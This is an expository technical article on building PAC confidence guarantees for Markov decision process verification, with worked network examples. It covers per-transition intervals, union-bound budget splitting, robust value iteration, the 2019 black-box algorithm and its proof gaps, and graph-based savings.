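# Combining Confidence Levels for Individual Transitions into a Guarantee for a Whole Verified System

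## From confidence about single transitions to confidence about a whole system

Probabilistic verification means calculating how likely a system is to do what its designers want, such as how likely a drone is to reach its landing zone without hitting anything, or a network protocol is to deliver a message. Classical methods assume that the modeller knows every probability in the model exactly. In practice, the modeller has usually estimated these probabilities from data, and any of the estimates may be inaccurate. A verifier then has to combine many uncertain estimates into one statement about the whole system and calculate how likely that statement is to be wrong.

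Treating the estimates as exact can lead to false conclusions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) give the example of a learned model of sepsis treatment in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. Under the estimated probabilities, a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome. But the same data may also support other models in which the patient does badly whatever the dose.

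### Models, policies and values

The usual model for a system that mixes choice with chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states and, in each state, one or more available actions. Each state-action pair, meaning a state and an action available in it, has its own probability distribution over next states. A transition is a state, an action and one possible next state, with its probability. The Markov assumption is that the distribution over next states depends only on the current state and action.

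A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Some authors call it a strategy, scheduler or controller. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, and we can ask for the probability of ever reaching some set of states, such as "message delivered" or "drone crashed". The reachability value is the best such probability over all policies, or the worst if the states are undesirable. Most work in this field aims to bound this value.

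Statistical model checking verifies such a property from sampled behaviour, with a stated error probability. The strongest result it can normally give is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that the reported value is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure budget δ is the total probability with which the final statement may be wrong, and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

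What the verifier knows beforehand also matters. In a grey-box setting, the possible next states are known but their probabilities are not; in a black-box setting, neither is known. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use a coin to show why the black-box setting is much harder. If the coin has any chance of landing heads, the probability of eventually seeing heads in endless tosses is 1; otherwise it is 0. We cannot distinguish the two cases from a finite run of tails. Black-box methods therefore need an extra assumption, typically a known lower limit on every non-zero probability. The rest of this section assumes a grey-box setting.

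### A confidence interval for one transition

To estimate the unknown probability p of a single transition, an analyst tries the action n times and counts the k tries that land in the next state in question. Each try is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, so the natural estimate is the observed share p̂ = k/n. A confidence interval around this estimate is computed from the data by a method that, for a sample size fixed in advance, captures the true p with probability at least 1 − δ′, whatever p is. Here δ′ is the failure budget of one interval, and δ is the failure budget of the whole analysis.

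The simplest method rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its mean. For coin tosses, the chance that p̂ and p differ by w or more is at most 2·exp(−2nw²). Setting this equal to δ′ and solving for w gives the half-width:

w = √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) )

The interval runs from p̂ − w to p̂ + w, cut off at 0 and 1. With 400 heads in 1,000 tosses and δ′ = 0.1, the half-width w is about 0.039, so the interval is roughly 0.36 to 0.44. Halving the width takes four times as many samples, because w shrinks with the square root of n. Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional samples, because the required n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ′.

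Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity, and it pays for that generality. As Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out, methods built specifically for coin tosses do better. The best known goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. It discards every candidate value of p that would make the observed count too surprising. The lower end of the interval is the p at which k or more successes would have probability δ′/2, and the upper end is the p at which k or fewer would have probability δ′/2. In a formula:

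[ B(δ′/2; k, n − k + 1), B(1 − δ′/2; k + 1, n − k) ]

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, which statistics libraries provide. If k = 0, the lower end is 0, and if k = n, the upper end is 1.

In an example from *Confidence intervals*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, an inspector finds four defective items among twenty, and the 90% Clopper-Pearson interval for the defect rate runs from 0.071 to 0.401. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval for the same data, from 0 to 0.474.

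The Clopper-Pearson interval is often called "exact", which is slightly misleading. Its chance of containing p is never below 1 − δ′, but for many values of p it is higher, so the interval is often wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) weighs this extra width against the benefit of guaranteed coverage, and notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals despite the width. The requirement makes sense for verification, because an argument that combines thousands of intervals needs each one to reach its stated confidence whatever the value of p and the sample size. Several popular textbook intervals do so only on average over p, or only for large samples.

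### From many intervals to one statement

Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the analyst computes a 90% confidence interval for each. As many as 100 of the intervals could be expected to miss the true value, so together they are nearly useless as a description of the model. The standard remedy is to compute each interval at a much higher confidence level than the guarantee for the whole model requires. For a model with N unknown transitions and a total allowed failure probability δ, the procedure is as follows.

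1. Give each transition the budget δ/N, and compute its confidence interval with δ′ = δ/N.
2. Apply the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. N intervals that each miss with probability at most δ/N produce at least one miss with probability at most δ. So all N intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Collect the intervals into an interval MDP, a model in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. If all the intervals hold, the true model is one of the models inside it.
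4. Compute the worst and the best value of the property over all models inside the interval MDP. If the true model is among them, the true value lies between the two.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) presents the argument in much this form. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes the result in step 3 as standard. Statisticians know steps 1 and 2 as the Bonferroni correction.

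Steps 3 and 4 are deterministic. If the true model lies inside the intervals, then for any fixed policy, the lowest success probability over all models inside the intervals cannot exceed the success probability in the true model. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) state this as an implication with no probability attached in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. It holds for every policy, including the best one, and the same reasoning with "highest" in place of "lowest" gives the upper bound. All the statistical risk therefore comes from steps 1 and 2. After completing those steps, an analyst can examine ten policies, or ten properties, on the same interval MDP without increasing the total error probability.

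The union bound holds even when the intervals depend on each other. They do here, because the probabilities of all transitions from one state-action pair add up to 1, so an overestimate of one tends to come with an underestimate of another. The data behind each single interval must still be independent, which the Markov assumption ensures as long as the system itself stays the same. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) cautions that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once the underlying distribution drifts, and no choice of δ makes up for this. The argument also assumes that the interval is computed only once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Kueffner and colleagues show that it fails if the interval is checked repeatedly until it looks narrow enough.

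The computation in step 4 is called robust value iteration. Ordinary value iteration assigns 1 to every goal state and 0 to all others, then repeatedly replaces the number at each non-goal state with the best available average of the numbers at its next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. The robust version has only intervals for these probabilities, so at every step it uses the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find them without heavy optimization. The method sorts the next states from the lowest current number to the highest and gives each one the lower end of its interval. These lower ends add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability goes to the worst next state until it reaches the upper end of its interval, then to the second worst, and so on until none remains.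 Sorting in the opposite order gives the most favourable probabilities, and so the upper bound.

Loops in the model make the upper bound harder to compute. An end component is a set of states and actions within which some policy can stay forever and reach every state of the set. Inside one, a bound that starts too high can stay too high, because each state's bound is computed from the bounds of the others. Tools have to detect end components and treat them separately.

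### An example by hand

A small invented network has four states: *start*, *relay*, *delivered* and *lost*. In *start*, the sender can transmit directly or broadcast. A broadcast sometimes reaches the receiver immediately. If it doesn't, a relay station may pick it up and forward it. *Delivered* and *lost* are final states. An engineer tries each of the three state-action pairs 1,000 times and wants a statement about the best achievable delivery probability with δ = 0.1.

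There are seven transitions to estimate, so each gets a budget of 0.1/7, about 0.014. The Hoeffding half-width is √(ln(140)/2,000), or about 0.0497. Rounding it up to 0.05 widens the intervals slightly, so the guarantee still holds.

| State and action | Next state | Count in 1,000 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, transmit directly | delivered | 700 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| start, transmit directly | lost | 300 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
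| start, broadcast | relay | 600 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| start, broadcast | delivered | 300 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| start, broadcast | lost | 100 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| relay, forward | delivered | 800 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| relay, forward | lost | 200 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The calculation of the lower bound starts at the relay, where the least favourable probabilities are 0.75 for *delivered* and 0.25 for *lost*, so the relay has a value of 0.75. Direct transmission from *start* has a worst-case value of 0.65. For broadcasting, the next states from worst to best are *lost* (value 0), *relay* (0.75) and *delivered* (1). The lower ends of their probability intervals are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.25, which add up to 0.85 and leave 0.15 to assign, worst state first. Adding 0.10 to *lost* brings it to its upper end of 0.15. The remaining 0.05 goes to *relay*, bringing it to 0.60, and *delivered* stays at 0.25. The worst-case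 value of broadcasting is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.70. This is higher than 0.65, so the lower bound on the value is 0.70.

The upper bound comes from the same calculation in reverse, with the leftover probability going to the best outcomes first. The relay delivers the message with probability at most 0.85, and direct transmission with probability at most 0.75. For the broadcast, the leftover 0.15 first raises *delivered* to 0.35 and then *relay* to 0.60, which gives 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.86. The engineer can now state, with 90% confidence, that the best policy delivers a message with probability between 0.70 and 0.86. Treating the observed shares as exact would have given 0.78, with no indication of how far to trust it.

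The final interval is 0.16 wide, although no single transition interval is wider than 0.10. Errors at the start and at the relay add up, and the bounds assume the worst case for all of them at once. Estimating from complete runs avoids this pessimism. It also remains unclear which action is better, because their ranges of delivery probability overlap (0.70 to 0.86 for broadcasting and 0.65 to 0.75 for direct transmission). Even so, an engineer who chooses to broadcast has a certified delivery probability of at least 0.70.

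Narrower intervals for single transitions give a narrower final range. At the same confidence level, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.07 wide for the count of 700 and about 0.05 wide for the count of 100. Carrying these intervals through the same steps narrows the final range to roughly 0.73 to 0.82, using the same 3,000 samples.

### What the even split costs

Dividing the budget by N looks ruinous for a large model. A system with a million transitions leaves each of them a failure probability of one in ten million when δ = 0.1. But the half-width depends on the budget only through a logarithm. Putting δ′ = δ/N into Hoeffding's formula and solving for the number of samples gives:

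n = ln(2N/δ) / (2w²)

| Transitions N | ln(2N/δ) for δ = 0.1 | Samples per pair for w = 0.01 | Compared with N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | about 15,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | about 49,500 | 3.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | about 84,000 | 5.6 times |

A million simultaneous statements require less than six times as many samples per state-action pair as a single statement. Greater precision increases the requirement much more, since cutting the half-width to a quarter takes sixteen times as many samples, whatever the size of the model. With 1,000 transitions, tightening the final confidence level from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.001 raises the requirement by only a little under half.

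Realistic models fall inside the range of the table. The drone-navigation benchmark that Schnitzer, Abate and Parker used in 2024 has 86,912 transitions, and an even Hoeffding split over all of them at δ = 0.1 would need about 4.8 times as many samples per pair as a single interval. Overcounting transitions also has a limited effect, because the sample requirement grows logarithmically with the count. Their 2024 paper divides the budget by the number of unknown transitions, whereas their 2026 paper divides it by the number of all conceivable combinations of state, action and next state, most of which never occur in a typical model. For a model with 1,000 states, two actions per state and two possible next states per action, this raises the count from 4,000 to two million but the sample requirement by only about 55%.

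Large models still take many samples to verify. The figures in the table are per state-action pair, and every pair needs its own samples. A model with a million transitions and two next states per pair has 500,000 pairs, so at 84,000 samples each it needs about 42 billion. The split accounts for a factor of 5.6 in that total. The rest comes from the size of the model and the precision required of every part, including parts that may hardly matter for the property.

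### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The engineer's statement about the network contains two kinds of probability. The range from 0.70 to 0.86 is for the probability of delivery under the best policy, which means that between 14% and 30% of messages get lost. The 90% describes the method that produced the range. According to NIST's glossary entry *Confidence interval*, if you sample the same population many times and compute an interval each time, about the stated share of the intervals should contain the true value. Here, if many engineers each collected 3,000 fresh samples from the same network and followed the same steps, at least nine in ten of them would get a range that contains the true delivery probability.

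The literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning chance that belongs to the system, and the second epistemic, meaning lack of knowledge about the system. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice among several coins. A player who knows every coin's bias can pick the best one and still lose the toss, while a player who doesn't know the biases can't be sure which coin to pick. More tosses help the second player learn the biases, but they don't improve the first player's odds. Similarly, a million more test messages would narrow the engineer's range almost to a point, but the network would still lose messages at the same rate.

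Confusing the confidence level with the delivery probability leads to mistakes. A system "verified with 99.9% confidence" may have a delivery probability between 0.01 and 0.02, even though the phrase can suggest a reliable system. It is also wrong to multiply the two figures and report 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 as the chance that a message arrives. The two can move in opposite directions. If the engineer tightens δ from 0.1 to 0.001 and keeps the same data, the half-width grows from 0.05 to 0.069 and the range widens to about 0.67 to 0.89. Confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, while the certified delivery probability falls from 0.70 to about 0.67, although the network has not changed.

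The failure budget also does not limit how far the final range can be from the true value when it misses. The real chance of a miss is usually smaller than δ, though, because the range is often still correct when a transition interval misses the true probability only slightly, or in a part of the model that the best policy never visits.

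## An even split over all transitions: the 2019 algorithm for unknown decision processes

The engineer in the network example knew where each action could lead and had already tried every action 1,000 times. An analyst who can only run an unknown system from its starting state has neither advantage. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first practical algorithm for this black-box setting. It discovers states by simulation, splits the failure budget evenly over all the transitions those states might have, and returns lower and upper bounds on the reachability value. It also handles games in which an opponent controls some states.

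The analyst must be able to list the available actions in any state that a run reaches. The only other prior knowledge needed is a number p_min no larger than the smallest non-zero transition probability in the system. Ashok and colleagues consider knowing p_min a light assumption. Chemists usually know limits on reaction rates, for example, and the smallest probability in a model written for the model checker PRISM is easy to find without building the whole model. Kueffner and colleagues also report the opposite view, that when the probabilities are error rates, a lower limit can be hard to justify even though the possible transitions may be well known.

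### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm works in rounds, each with its own share of the failure budget.

1. Run the system many times from the initial state and count how often each action leads to each next state. The experiments used 10,000 runs per round.
2. Divide the round's budget over the transitions and compute a lower estimate for each transition probability.
3. Start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 for every state except the goal states, and tighten both by value iteration with the lower estimates.
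4. Stop if the two bounds at the initial state are less than ε apart. Otherwise start another round.

In the first round, the simulation picks actions at random. After that, it picks the action with the highest upper bound in each state. That action is either good or poorly explored, so more samples of it are useful. Clearly worse actions get few samples, and the simulation may never visit parts of the system that only those actions reach.

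For a transition that occurred k times in n tries, the lower estimate is:

T̂ = max(0, k/n − c), with c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2n) )

Here δ_T is the error probability allowed for one transition. The margin c comes from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, because only an estimate above the true probability counts as an error. The logarithm therefore contains 1/δ_T instead of 2/δ_T.

The algorithm needs no upper estimates. The lower estimates for a state-action pair normally add up to less than 1, and the leftover probability could belong to any next state, including one that no run has reached yet. For the lower bound, the algorithm assumes that all the leftover probability leads to failure, and for the upper bound, that all of it leads to the goal:

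L(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, t) · L(t)

U(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, t) · U(t) + 1 − Σ T̂(s, a, t)

The sums run over all next states t that have occurred. In the grey-box version, the analyst also knows how many next states each pair has. Once all have appeared, the leftover probability can only go to them, so the lower bound uses the worst of their values and the upper bound uses the best.

In the paper's example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. In five tries, it reaches the goal once and the dead end four times. With δ_T = 0.1, the margin c is √(ln(10)/10), or about 0.48. The lower estimate for the goal is 0, because 0.2 − 0.48 is negative, and the lower estimate for the dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. Since the dead end has value 0, the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.68, while the lower bound stays at 0. Although the sample was unlucky, this range still contains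 the true value, 0.5. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05, and the range narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55.

### How the budget reaches each transition

In a black-box setting, the analyst can't count the transitions, because some may not have occurred yet. But every next state has a probability of at least p_min, so a state-action pair has at most 1/p_min next states. This gives the budget for one transition:

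δ_T = δ_k · p_min / (number of explored state-action pairs)

where δ_k is the budget of round k. With δ_k = 0.1, p_min = 0.01 and 1,000 explored pairs, each transition gets 0.1 × 0.01 / 1,000, or one millionth.

This allows for 100,000 transitions. If every pair has only two next states, there are actually 2,000, and an exact count would give each transition a share 50 times as large. As with the splits in the previous section, the number of samples depends on the share only through its logarithm, so the overcount raises that number by only about 40%.

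The small example with five tries uses the entire 0.1 for each transition. An appendix to the paper correctly divides the 0.1 among six pairs with at most two next states each, which gives δ_T = 0.1/12, or about 0.008. With that value, the same five tries would lower the upper bound only to about 0.89.

Each round computes new estimates that may be wrong, so the rounds also have to share the budget. The first round gets δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the analyst can stop after any round and report the current range.

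Each halving of the budget adds 0.69 to ln(1/δ_T). Kueffner and colleagues prove that the interval widths do not converge to zero if the budget halves every round while the number of new samples per round stays constant, as in the 2019 experiments. For a pair that each run samples once, 10,000 runs per round give n = 10,000·k after k rounds, while ln(1/δ_T) has grown by 0.69·k. The margin therefore levels off at √(0.69/20,000), or about 0.006. For a pair that only one run in a hundred reaches, it levels off at about 0.06. Increasing the number of runs from round to round avoids this. Ashok and colleagues prove that some schedule reaches any desired precision, although the schedule in their proof is far too long to use.

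### Recognising an end component

A run that enters an end component without a goal state might continue forever, so the simulation needs a rule for stopping it. Value iteration also needs to recognise end components, because the upper bounds of their states depend on each other and can stay at 1. A graph search finds the end components when the transitions are known, but in a black-box setting, a set of states may look closed only because no run has left it yet.

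The test again relies on p_min. If an action can leave the set, it does so with probability at least p_min at each try. The probability that n tries all stay inside is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Requiring this to be no larger than δ_T gives:

n ≥ ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min)

Six tries are enough when p_min = 1/3 and δ_T = 0.1. With p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 0.000001, every action that appears to stay inside the set needs 1,375 tries. Once all these actions have been tried enough, the algorithm lowers the upper bound of every state in the set to the highest upper bound among the actions leading out, or to 0 if there is no way out and no goal inside.

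A more cautious p_min of 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes the transition budget ten times smaller, which raises the number of samples needed for a given margin by only 17%. But the end-component test then needs about 16,100 tries per action instead of 1,375. The test also covers actions that runs rarely reach, and Ashok and colleagues name these rarely visited parts of end components as the next bottleneck.

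### Results from 2019

The evaluation covered 16 combinations of a model and a property, most from a standard benchmark collection, with 30 minutes for each. With grey-box knowledge, the range was narrower than 0.01 in 15 of the 16 cases. With black-box knowledge, it was narrower than 0.1 in only six cases, and in five others it stayed at the trivial range from 0 to 1.

The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the number of steps an earlier method needs before it can change a single bound. That method is based on delayed Q-learning, a reinforcement learning technique.

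| Model | States | Width, grey box | Width, black box | Steps before first update, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 | 10^338 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 10^1,801 |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.001 | 0.285 | 10^1,888 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 | 10^9,947 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 | 10^110,097 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 | 10^129,430 |

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the 2014 paper that introduced the earlier method, presents that method mainly as a proof that such guarantees are possible. The earlier method stores a fixed number of values per state-action pair, however many next states the pair has, but it has to average a huge batch of samples before it can update a bound. The 2019 algorithm keeps a count for every transition,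 which takes more memory but lets it use the first few samples.

A model's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. For rabin-3, the simulation visited only 7% of the states in the grey-box setting and 4% in the black-box setting, and the resulting ranges were still narrow. But a 41-state Markov chain with a true value of 0.7, which the paper tested separately, ended with a range from 0.11 to 0.99 even with grey-box knowledge.

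The gap between the two settings comes mostly from how they treat leftover probability. In wlan-0, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1. With grey-box knowledge, if every next state has a lower bound of 1, the leftover probability also gets the value 1, so the exact transition probabilities don't matter. With black-box knowledge, some leftover probability counts as failure at every step. If an action has led to the same next state in 10,000 out of 10,000 tries, the lower estimate for that transition is 0.974 with a budget of one millionth. A path of twenty such steps has a lower bound of about 0.59.

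These figures come from the original code, which Kueffner and colleagues later found had a bug that kept it from distributing the confidence properly. If transitions received more than their share, the correct ranges would be somewhat wider than the reported ones. Kueffner and colleagues reimplemented the method for their comparison, and their best new methods needed far fewer samples. They still call it the only sound approach they know of besides their own, because the other methods in their survey use the whole budget again in every round.

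### Two gaps in the proof

The union bound adds up failure probabilities that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. In the 2019 algorithm, each transition's share δ_T depends on how many state-action pairs the simulation has found. The proof adds up the shares as if this number were fixed, but it is random and can be small when it needs to be larger.

Suppose an action usually returns to the same state and only rarely leads into a large new part of the system. If the rare outcome does not occur, the lower estimate for returning may be too high, an error the budget has to cover. The algorithm then also explores fewer pairs, so every transition gets a larger share of the budget and therefore a smaller margin. As a result, the margins are smallest in the runs where the estimates are most likely to be wrong.

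This doesn't show that the algorithm fails more often than stated. Hoeffding's inequality leaves a lot of slack, and every range in the paper's appendix contains the true value. But forty ranges are too few to reveal an excess of rare failures, and the proof as written doesn't rule one out.

The other gap concerns overlooked exits from end components. According to the proof, they need no budget of their own, because overlooking an exit would imply that some transition estimate is too high, and the budget already covers that error. This step requires the inequality

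p_min > M · √( −ln(1 − p_min) / 2 )

where M is the number of next states of the pair. For p_min = 0.5 and M = 2, the right side is about 1.18, so the inequality is false. In fact it is false for every p_min between 0 and 1 when M is at least 2. Since −ln(1 − p_min) is at least p_min, the right side is at least √(2·p_min), which is larger than p_min.

Overlooked exits therefore need their own budget. Reserving a second share of the same size for each possible transition covers them, and halving all the shares keeps the total at δ_k. In the example with one millionth per transition, this takes only about 5% more samples.

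### Committing the budget before exploring

An appendix by Kueffner and colleagues describes how to divide a budget δ among an unknown number of states. The analyst could reserve δ/2 for the first 1,000 states that the simulation discovers, δ/4 for the next 1,000, and so on. Chance still determines which state comes 1,500th, but its share is fixed in advance. Its samples come from tries made after its discovery, so the events leading to the discovery can't bias them. The union bound then applies to positions in the discovery order instead of to a random set of states.

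Halving the budget for each new block requires many more samples in large models. In a model with 100,000 states, the last of the 100 blocks gets δ/2^100. With δ = 0.1 and one share per state, a state in that block needs about 5.7 times as many samples as under an even split. Shares that shrink more slowly avoid most of this increase. If block i gets 6δ/(π²i²), the shares still add up to δ, but a state in the last block needs only about 1.4 times as many samples as under an even split.

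The same appendix separates learning which transitions exist from estimating their probabilities. For example, the analyst can use half the budget for the first task. For each pair, the analyst computes lower estimates for the probabilities of the next states seen so far and keeps sampling until the estimates sum to at least 1 − p_min. Any unseen next state would need a probability of at least p_min, so none can remain at that point. Once this holds for every pair, the problem becomes a grey-box problem, and the analyst uses the other half of the budget for the intervals.

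The number of tries needed depends on the test. With Hoeffding estimates, two next states, p_min = 0.01 and an error probability of one millionth per transition, the lower estimates add up to 0.99 only after about 276,000 tries. The formula from the end-component test needs far fewer. After 1,375 tries, the probability of having missed any particular next state is at most one millionth. A pair has at most 100 next states, so over 1,000 pairs the total probability of missing one is at most 0.1.

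*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar shortcut. It applies the grey-box formulas to a black-box system and adds the probability of a missed next state to the failure budget. With p_min = 0.05 and 200 tries, that probability is only 0.000035. This seems to be a good use of the budget, because for wlan-0, ranges that were nearly useless with black-box knowledge became exact with grey-box knowledge.

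### Long-run averages and temporal logic

Agarwal and colleagues mainly wanted to extend the 2019 method from reachability to long-run average reward, such as the average number of messages a server handles per step. They keep its division of the budget over transitions and its end-component test. Almost every run eventually settles in some end component, and rewards earned before then do not affect the average. The analyst therefore has to bound the average within each end component and then find the best way to reach a good one.

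To do both at once, they scale all rewards to between 0 and 1 and add an artificial action called "stay" to every state of a likely end component. If the best average inside the component lies between 0.6 and 0.7, "stay" leads to a success state with probability 0.6, to a failure state with probability 0.3, and to an undecided state with the remaining 0.1. The best probability of reaching success is a lower bound on the long-run average, and the best probability of reaching either success or the undecided state is an upper bound. This turns the task into a reachability problem, and more samples reduce the probability of the undecided state. However, their algorithm divides the full δ again in each round instead of halving it, so it loses the 2019 version's protection against repeated checks.

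Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements over whole runs, such as "return to the charging station again and again, and never enter the stairwell". *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) notes that the 2019 method could in principle cover such requirements, although the 2019 paper doesn't discuss them. The standard construction translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run and tracks progress. Each state of the combined model pairs a system state with an automaton state. Whether a run satisfies the formula depends on the end component in which it settles, so the analyst again computes the probability of reaching a good one. The automaton adds no transition probabilities to estimate.

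Like any black-box method, Perez and colleagues' algorithm needs some prior knowledge, but it uses a "recurrence time" instead of p_min. The recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with high probability, a run has made at least two visits to every state of the component it will never leave.

An analyst who knows only p_min can calculate an upper limit for the recurrence time, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of states. For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and a 10% chance of exceeding it, the limit is about 600 billion steps. The 2019 algorithm uses p_min only to count possible next states and to test end components, so it doesn't need a worst-case limit on run length.

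### Intervals that include zero

In the example with five tries, the lower estimate for the goal was 0, although the action had reached the goal once. An interval that starts at 0 allows a model in which the transition doesn't exist, and this can reduce the lower bound on the probability of eventually reaching the goal from 1 to 0. Suppose an action reaches the goal with a small probability and otherwise leaves the system where it was, so the policy can try again. If the interval for success runs from 0 to 0.03, success may be impossible, so the lower bound is 0. If it runs from 0.0001 to 0.03, repeated tries eventually succeed with probability 1, so the lower bound is 1.

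In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, which covers temporal logic, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero. All models inside a stable interval MDP have the same graph and therefore the same end components, so the analyst can find the good end components first and then calculate the worst-case probability of reaching one, much as in an ordinary MDP.

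In an unstable interval MDP, the worst case can involve removing transitions as the run proceeds, so the analysis becomes a game against an opponent. Bahmani and colleagues give an example where the usual two steps, finding the states where success is certain and then maximising the probability of reaching them, produce the wrong answer. One action leads with probability 1/3 to a state where success is certain, and otherwise to failure. With the other action, the opponent can keep sending the run back to where it started, but loses if it does so forever. Always choosing this second action guarantees success with probability at least 2/3. An analyst following the usual two steps would choose the first action and report 1/3.

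The game also restricts the choice of automaton. Many compact automata are nondeterministic, so the policy has to choose some of their moves during the run. For stable models, these choices only have to work when outcomes are random. Unstable models need automata whose choices, based only on the run so far, also work against an opponent, and these automata can be much larger.

The lower end of a Hoeffding interval can take many samples to rise above zero. With a budget of one millionth, a transition that occurs in 1% of tries has a lower estimate of 0 until the pair has about 69,000 samples. But a transition that has occurred even once must exist, so its probability is at least p_min. The analyst can therefore raise the lower end of its interval to p_min without using any of the failure budget. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* goes further and assumes from the start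 that the analyst knows a positive lower limit for every transition.

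## Spending no budget on transitions that cannot affect the property

An even split reserves part of the failure budget for every transition, including those that cannot affect the answer. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid much of this waste by examining the model's graph before estimating anything. The method needs a grey-box setting, or a black-box one in which the analyst has already learned the graph.

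Earlier algorithms combined two tasks that can be separated. Learning the model means estimating every transition probability to a given precision, while bounding a property means finding a range for one value. For a die that may be loaded, learning the model means estimating six probabilities, but the property might only be the chance of an even number. Learning the whole model first can take more work than the property requires, and it doesn't ensure a narrow range for the property's value.

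### What the graph settles without data

The invented network below has twelve transitions. A message from *start* goes either directly to the east hub or to a router, which forwards it to the west hub or loses it. The hubs can pass the message to each other, and the east hub can transmit it to the receiver. The receiver checks the message and requests a new copy until a check succeeds. The engineer wants to know the highest achievable probability of delivery.

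| State and action | Possible next states | Estimates needed |
|---|---|---|
| start, send | east hub, router | 1 |
| router, forward | west hub, lost | 1 |
| east hub, pass | east hub, west hub | 0 |
| west hub, pass | east hub, west hub | 0 |
| east hub, transmit | receiver, lost | 1 |
| receiver, check | receiver, delivered | 0 |

The receiver needs no estimate because repeated checks eventually succeed with probability 1. A graph search finds the states whose value must be 1 and those whose value must be 0 because no path leads from them to the goal. If one action is enough to give a state the value 1, the state's other actions need no budget either.

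The two hubs form an end component under the action *pass*. From either hub, repeated passing brings the message to the other with probability 1, whatever the transition probabilities are. Both hubs therefore have the same best value, and only the action that leaves them affects it. Meggendorfer and colleagues extend this to states from which a run cannot avoid entering the component. A state that enters it under only some policies can have a different value. For example, a state with a choice between a dead end and an even chance of success can reach the dead end with certainty, but its best value is 0.5, while the dead end's is 0.

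Each of the other three pairs has two next states. Their probabilities sum to 1, so one lies between 0.2 and 0.3 exactly when the other lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and one share of the budget covers both intervals. This works less well with three next states, because calculating the third probability from the other two adds their errors and doubles the width of its interval. A pair with only one next state needs no estimate.

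Three estimates remain, so each gets a budget of 0.1/3 instead of 0.1/12. Which estimates can be omitted depends on the property. If the engineer also asks how likely delivery is within 20 steps, the time spent passing and checking matters, so the other three pairs need estimates too. Unlike a full interval MDP, a reduced one supports only properties that don't depend on the omitted transitions. With several properties, the engineer has to divide the budget among all transitions that affect at least one of them.

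### Chains and fragments

The analyst can also replace a group of states, which Meggendorfer and colleagues call a fragment, with the probabilities of leaving it through each exit. The simplest case is a chain, in which a state, such as the router, has only one state-action pair leading to it. The engineer can count how many messages from *start* reach either hub instead of estimating what happens at *start* and at the router separately.

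Suppose the engineer sends 1,000 messages. Of these, 600 go straight to the east hub and 400 to the router, which forwards 300 and loses 100. The east hub transmits 900 messages, of which 810 reach the receiver. The table shows how the range for the delivery probability changes when the engineer applies the savings one after another, using Hoeffding intervals and δ = 0.1.

| Savings applied so far | Estimates | Budget for each | Delivery probability |
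|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0.0083 | 0.717 to 0.900 |
| receiver has value 1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.719 to 0.899 |
| hubs form an end component | 6 | 0.017 | 0.723 to 0.894 |
| one estimate for two next states | 3 | 0.033 | 0.730 to 0.888 |
| start and router merged | 2 | 0.050 | 0.732 to 0.892 |
| hubs merged with them | 1 | 0.100 | 0.771 to 0.849 |

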